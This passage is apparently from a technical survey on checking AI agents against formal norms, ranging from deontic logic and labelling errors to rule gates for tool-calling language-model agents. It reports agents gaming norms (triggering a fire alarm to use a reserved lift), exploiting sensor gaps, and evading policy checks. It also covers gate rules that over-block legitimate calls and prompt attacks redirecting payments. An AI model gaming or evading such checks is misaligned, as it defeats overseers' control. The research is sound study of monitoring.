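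The number of states is the main obstacle to checking a policy. In the Pac-Man maze with 97 food pellets, each pellet is either present or eaten, which alone gives 2⁹⁷ combinations. If no norm mentions the pellets, the filter can ignore them and give a verdict for every state with little computation. These verdicts do not show which action the policy chooses in each state or which states the agent reaches. The policy may choose different actions in two states with the same labels because the pellets affect its choice.

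A designer who can describe both the environment and the policy as rules can use the PSPACE-complete part of DeoTEL to check whether every possible trace complies. This is realistic for a hand-written controller, but a neural network is hard to express in this form.

The usual alternative is to test the policy on a sample of games. The expected non-compliance count makes this easier because it discounts later steps, so a tester can stop each game early. Each step adds at most 1 before discounting, so all the steps after the first T together add at most γᵀ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, stopping after 66 steps omits less than 0.01 from the count. With a factor of 0.99, the same accuracy takes 917 steps.

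Testing a sample of games is less useful when violations are rare. If an agent violates no norm in 1,000 independent test games, the tester can be 95% confident only that violations occur in fewer than about 0.3% of games. Lowering this limit to 0.003% would take about 100,000 games without a violation. Fast verdicts shorten such tests, but playing the games still takes time.

### How large the tests have been

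Neufeld tested the filter only on the merchant's game, with a small map and three norms. The Pac-Man experiments with the supervisor use larger mazes but at most two ghosts and short norm bases.

In principle, the filter works equally well with a neural network, because it depends only on the labels and the action, not on how the policy chooses the action. But a neural policy often receives images or sensor readings, so another component has to produce the labels, and running it makes every check take longer.

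No published test seems to report the running time of a neural policy combined with a large norm base and a theorem prover or answer set solver. The closest evidence comes from the neural networks that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained to play Pac-Man with restraining bolts. But restraining bolts do not call a prover, so the experiment does not measure how long prover queries would take.

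## Errors in the norms and in the reading of the state

A prover's verdict is correct only relative to the norm base and the state labels it receives. If a sensor fails to detect an attack or a designer mistranslates a rule, the verdict can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

### When a label is missing

Because Neufeld's supervisor negates every state label it does not receive, "the sensor reported no attack" becomes "there is no attack". Suppose bandits attack the pacifist merchant in a dangerous area. The number of violations depends on which labels reach the prover:

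| Labels supplied | Merchant fights | Merchant unloads |
|---|---|---|
| at_danger, attacked | 2 | 1 |
| at_danger | 1 | 1 |
| attacked | 0 | 0 |

If "attacked" is missing, the prover refutes a condition of the norm about negotiating, so the merchant no longer has a duty to negotiate. Fighting and unloading then each violate one norm. The supervisor allows both, and the merchant fights because that saves its goods.

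A missing "at_danger" label has a worse effect. The ban on being in danger counts as fulfilled, and the duty to negotiate does not apply because it covers only dangerous areas. Fighting is then judged fully compliant. SPINdle's log would show which norm it discarded and why, but only someone who already knew about the attack would have a reason to check it.

A missing label can hide a violation if the label triggers a duty, but it can also produce a false violation if the label triggers an exception. If the label "sea" is missing for a cottage by the sea, for example, the checker does not apply the exception and reports a permitted fence as a violation.

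Random errors do less damage in training than in supervision. Suppose the sensor misses one attack in ten. A supervised merchant that prefers fighting will fight during the missed attacks. If the merchant is trained with a penalty equal to the number of violations, the average penalty is 1.9 for fighting and 1 for unloading, so the penalties still favour unloading. But if the sensor fails only at night, the merchant can learn to fight at night.

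### Leaving a fact open

With explicit negation, the sensor software can supply "attacked" when it detects an attack, "¬attacked" when it has evidence that there is none, and neither when it cannot tell.

This distinction has no effect until the norm base uses it. In the DELX program for the merchant, the duty to negotiate requires "attacked", so it does not arise when the fact is open. Changing only that norm to "negotiate unless there is evidence that nobody is attacking" would create a new problem. Unloading counts as negotiating only during an attack, so the merchant could unload and still not fulfil the duty. A default avoids both problems:

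attacked ← at_danger, not ¬attacked

The program now infers an attack in any dangerous area unless there is evidence against it. DDL can express the same default as "at_danger ⇒C attacked", but only if the software stops adding "¬attacked" automatically, because a fact defeats a default. The drawback is that the merchant gives up its goods whenever the sensor cannot rule out an attack.

A checker can also consider both possibilities. With the rule "attacked ∨ ¬attacked", an answer set solver returns one answer set for each. If the merchant fights, it breaks the duty to negotiate in only one answer set, so the checker can report a possible violation.

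### Norms that depend on beliefs

In October 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni introduced a doxastic (concerned with belief) deontic logic that makes the agent's uncertainty part of the norm. It has one operator for what an agent believes and another for what it considers possible, so it can distinguish "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" from "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Only the second norm applies to a car that has no information.

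In this logic, obligations and prohibitions apply only to single atoms or to other norms about them, not to "and" or "or" combinations. An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction.

The agent has to solve an optimisation problem with these inputs:

- the facts and beliefs that its decision cannot change
- the atoms it controls, with a constraint on how it may combine them
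- the norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight

For each decision d, the agent considers every situation M that its beliefs leave open and adds up the weights of the norms it would violate there. It chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case total:

cost(d) = max over M of Σ v(n), summed over the norms n violated in M

Engesser and Ciabattoni illustrate this with a self-driving car. An emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and the car ought to move right (weight 1). It must not move right if there is a cyclist (weight 2). The car does not know whether there is one:

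| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The subjectively best decision, based on the car's beliefs, is to stay, but if there is no cyclist, the objectively best decision is to move right.

Judging an action by its worst case ignores probability. With these weights, a car that minimised the expected penalty would move right whenever it estimated the probability of a cyclist at less than 50%. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the open situations because some may be more likely than others. A designer still has to decide how unlikely a cyclist must be before the car may rule one out.

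#### When the two perspectives agree

Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite both norms so that they depend only on beliefs:

- Move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
- Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

Under these norms, staying has zero subjective and objective cost, and the norms can never conflict. Engesser and Ciabattoni call a problem "local" if the agent's beliefs determine whether each norm's condition holds and the agent either controls or has a definite belief about everything else that matters. They prove that the subjective and objective costs of every decision are equal if the problem is local and the agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are true.

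The car can still cause an accident when the two perspectives agree. If it wrongly believes that no cyclist is present, the rewritten norms require it to move right, and it hits the cyclist without violating either norm. Even the objective cost is zero, because the norms refer only to the car's beliefs. To detect such accidents afterwards, a designer should keep the original norm about actual cyclists for auditing. The logic cannot oblige an agent to hold a particular belief, but a designer could add a duty to look before moving.

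Local problems also translate in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT, for which solvers exist. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every "hard" condition and minimises the total weight of the "soft" conditions it fails. For each norm, the translation creates a variable that is true exactly when the decision violates the norm, and adds a soft condition that the variable is false. Finding the best decision can still take exponential time.

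Contrary-to-duty norms need no special rule here. If the ban on danger has weight v and the duty to negotiate has weight w, fighting carries a penalty of v + w and unloading a penalty of v, so the merchant unloads for any positive v and w. When more norms interact, the designer has to choose the weights carefully. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, and they leave constitutive norms to future work.

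### Writing down the law by hand

A perfect sensor does not help if the norm base misstates the law. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe eFLINT, a language for writing executable versions of laws, contracts and other rules. They divide a compliance check into three processes:

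- **Interpretation** turns the text into formal norms.
- **Qualification** establishes the facts of a case in the terms of those norms.
- **Assessment** applies the formal norms to these facts.

eFLINT automates assessment. The other two processes remain subjective, require legal expertise and may end in a dispute in court. For an artificial agent, writing the norm base is interpretation, and attaching state labels is part of qualification. The encoding of the AI Act that limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities, for example, contained a questionable interpretation that no prover could have detected.

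To formalise a text, an expert identifies the actions, duties, actors and facts in its sentences and copies them into frames. For example, one frame describes assisting with the contracting of a valid marriage. The actor is an ordinary (a senior cleric) or a priest, the interested parties are the spouses, and the act replaces a "marriage attempt" with a "valid marriage". A program can then track how each act in a case changes the facts and duties.

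eFLINT separates what an actor is permitted to do from what the actor has the legal power to do. Signing a purchase agreement creates a duty to pay, and someone without permission to sign may still have the power to create that duty. A checker that treated a forbidden signature as having no effect would miss the duty to pay.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues evaluate the language by reflecting on 11 software systems that use it, including an operational service that an industrial partner runs. The applications include run-time compliance checks, access control and model checking. The evaluation is good evidence that the language is versatile, but it does not measure how often two experts would formalise the same text in the same way. Van Binsbergen and colleagues expect different stakeholders to interpret norms differently. They conclude that no system can prevent all violations by design, so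 systems must be able to observe violations and respond to them.

### Learning norms from examples

Some norms are not written down anywhere. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, learn them from examples of expert behaviour using inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit given examples. Their system repeats these steps:

1. A neural network learns a policy for reaching its goal.
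2. The system looks for a state-action pair that the policy considers best but that never occurs in the expert examples. It treats this pair as forbidden.
3. A rule learner called ACUITY generalises the forbidden pairs into rules that a person can read.
4. The system adds penalties for breaking these rules to the network's reward and starts again.

In a traffic simulation, the system learned not to drive off the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added a pothole that blocks the road, along with examples of experts driving round it. The system learned a rule that keeps the car out of the pothole. Breaking a new rule carries a larger penalty than breaking an old one, so the car leaves the road briefly to avoid the pothole and then continues to its goal.

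Deane and Ray call these rules defeasible, but the new rule does not suspend the old one as an exception in DDL would. Leaving the road still carries a penalty, and the learned program still classifies it as invalid. A checker using this program would report a violation whichever way the car went. A user can prevent this by rejecting the original rule or by giving ACUITY an example that leads it to learn a rule that includes the exception.

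Step 2 also assumes that experts avoid an action because it is forbidden. They may have had no occasion to do it, and the system could then learn a ban that does not exist. Contrary-to-duty norms are even harder to learn, because examples of correct behaviour contain no violations and so cannot show what an agent should do after one. The published evaluation is a case study with a few learned rules and no accuracy figures.

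### From stakeholders' arguments to a trained agent

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (March 2026), combines learned norms with norm-guided training in a three-part pipeline.

The central part, π-NoCCHIO, trains an agent under the supervision of several advisors, each representing a stakeholder such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current state. These arguments can express exceptions to a norm and exceptions to those exceptions. For example, an emergency may be an argument against applying the ban on speeding, but the presence of children may defeat that argument and restore the ban. The outcome determines whether the agent has committed a violation, and the agent learns from this verdict.

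Alcaraz tested this part in four versions of a simulated taxi environment, measuring reward and violations during training for two ways of giving norms priority over the task. One of the two was a strict ranking.

Someone would normally have to write the advisors' arguments by hand, but the second part of the pipeline, an algorithm called ARIA, extracts them from data about past decisions. Alcaraz compared the accuracy of several versions of ARIA with that of a standard classifier on a range of data sets, and examined the explanations ARIA generates. Accuracy here means agreement with the decisions in the data, so if those decisions were biased, an accurate set of arguments would reproduce the bias.

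The remaining part deals with "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms. A delivery robot that may use a reserved lift during a fire alarm, for example, has a reason to set off the alarm. Neufeld had left a similar problem open, that of an agent which escapes a penalty by causing a conflict between norms. Alcaraz's tests of possible remedies vary three conditions:

- whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable
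- whether the agent could also reach its goal with full compliance
- whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by passing through a state that cancels the norm

The last condition matters because an agent can cancel a norm without trying to avoid it. Punishing every such case would also punish honest behaviour.

Each part has its own tests, so none of the tests seems to measure how a wrong argument from ARIA would affect the trained taxi's behaviour.

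### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Language models can also translate written rules, usually for an agent that is itself a language model and acts by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. The agent receives its company's policy as text but may not follow it, so a separate program checks each call.

Several of these systems use logic programs or solvers. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes one called FORGE, in which a language model translates the policy into Datalog, a simpler relative of ASP. On six selected customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98%. Other systems pass constraints to a solver at every call. *NOMOS* argues that this machinery is often unnecessary and measures how often the translated rules are wrong.

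#### A gate without a solver

In NOMOS, a language model proposes rules, and an ordinary program tests each one against the list of tools. The rules that pass form a gate that allows or blocks every call within microseconds. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot pass a check by claiming that the user agreed.

Many proposed rules were unusable. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as one that looks up a flight's status.

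Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated airline and retail customer service:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed | 79 | 53 |
| Rules with structural defects | 36.7% | 13.2% |
| Rules in the final gate | 10 | 5 |
| Violating calls without the gate | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Violating calls with the gate | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The last two rows cover only calls that change data. The airline agent also completed the same task more reliably across repeated attempts, so the gate did not achieve compliance just by stopping the agent's work.

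To find false alarms, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on recorded conversations in which the unsupervised agent succeeded. One rule in a development test would have refused 95.9% of the calls to the tool it governs. In the airline and retail tests, the worst rule would have refused five of the six recorded calls to its tool (83.3%). This was below the 90% threshold for a warning, so the method can leave in place a rule that blocks most legitimate uses of a tool.

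In a banking test without attacks, the agent completed 79.2% of its tasks without the gate and 70.8% with it. One rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the gate refuses because the account number appears only in the file. The same rule blocked every payment to an attacker's account in 288 trials, whereas 46.5% of attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded. In 8 trials, the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

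#### Verifying a plan before it starts

*Soteria* (2026) checks a language model's whole plan before the agent carries it out. It describes the possible states at each point by a logical formula. After a tool call, it adds what the tool guarantees about its result, and after a branch, it adds the condition for taking that branch. It then verifies that:

- every tool call satisfies the tool's requirements
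- the plan cannot get stuck
- every possible execution complies with the policy

In one example, a plan fetches a reservation, calculates a number of hours and then chooses between several branches. Soteria shows that at least one branch is available for every result that the two tools can return. The proof covers cases that a test run might miss, but its conclusion may not hold if a tool returns something that the tool's description excludes.

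#### Exceptions and violations

These systems can handle an exception if the translation includes it in a rule's condition, as in "block the change unless the airline cancelled the flight". They do not seem to have a counterpart to DDL's superiority relation, so adding an exception means rewriting or retranslating the rule.

Contrary-to-duty norms, which prescribe what to do after a violation, hardly fit the design. Soteria accepts a plan only if every execution complies, so these norms never apply. NOMOS can block a forbidden call but cannot make the agent carry out a required one. If a refund goes through without the customer's consent, NOMOS cannot enforce a duty to inform the customer.

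Duties to act cause a similar problem in *Sapien* (2026), whose policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls. *Sapien* allows a call if the sequence so far could still be the beginning of a permitted one. The check therefore misses an agent that stops before a required last step, because the agent never makes a call that would be rejected.

Labelling errors can also arise when a language model reads the state. Sapien leaves some conditions to a language-model classifier. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a program for each rule, such as one that checks whether a refund goes to the right place. Before each cancellation, the model also extracts the original payment method from the conversation record. If it extracts the wrong one, a correct program returns the wrong verdict, just as SPINdle does when "attacked" is missing.

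#### Comparing the rules with the text

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a written policy and its formal version should allow the same actions in every state the agent can reach, but adds that nobody can check this directly because the written version is ambiguous. A single ambiguity can change the measured violation rate substantially. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the share of violating calls without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause about user confirmation, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

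A solver can at least compare two formal versions. *MANTRA* (2026), a system for generating compliance tests, produces a set of checks and a separate model of the permitted procedure. A check might require the agent to look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. A solver then searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that one version accepts and the other rejects. Each such sequence points to an error in at least one version. If both versions contain the same misreading of a clause, the solver will not detect it.
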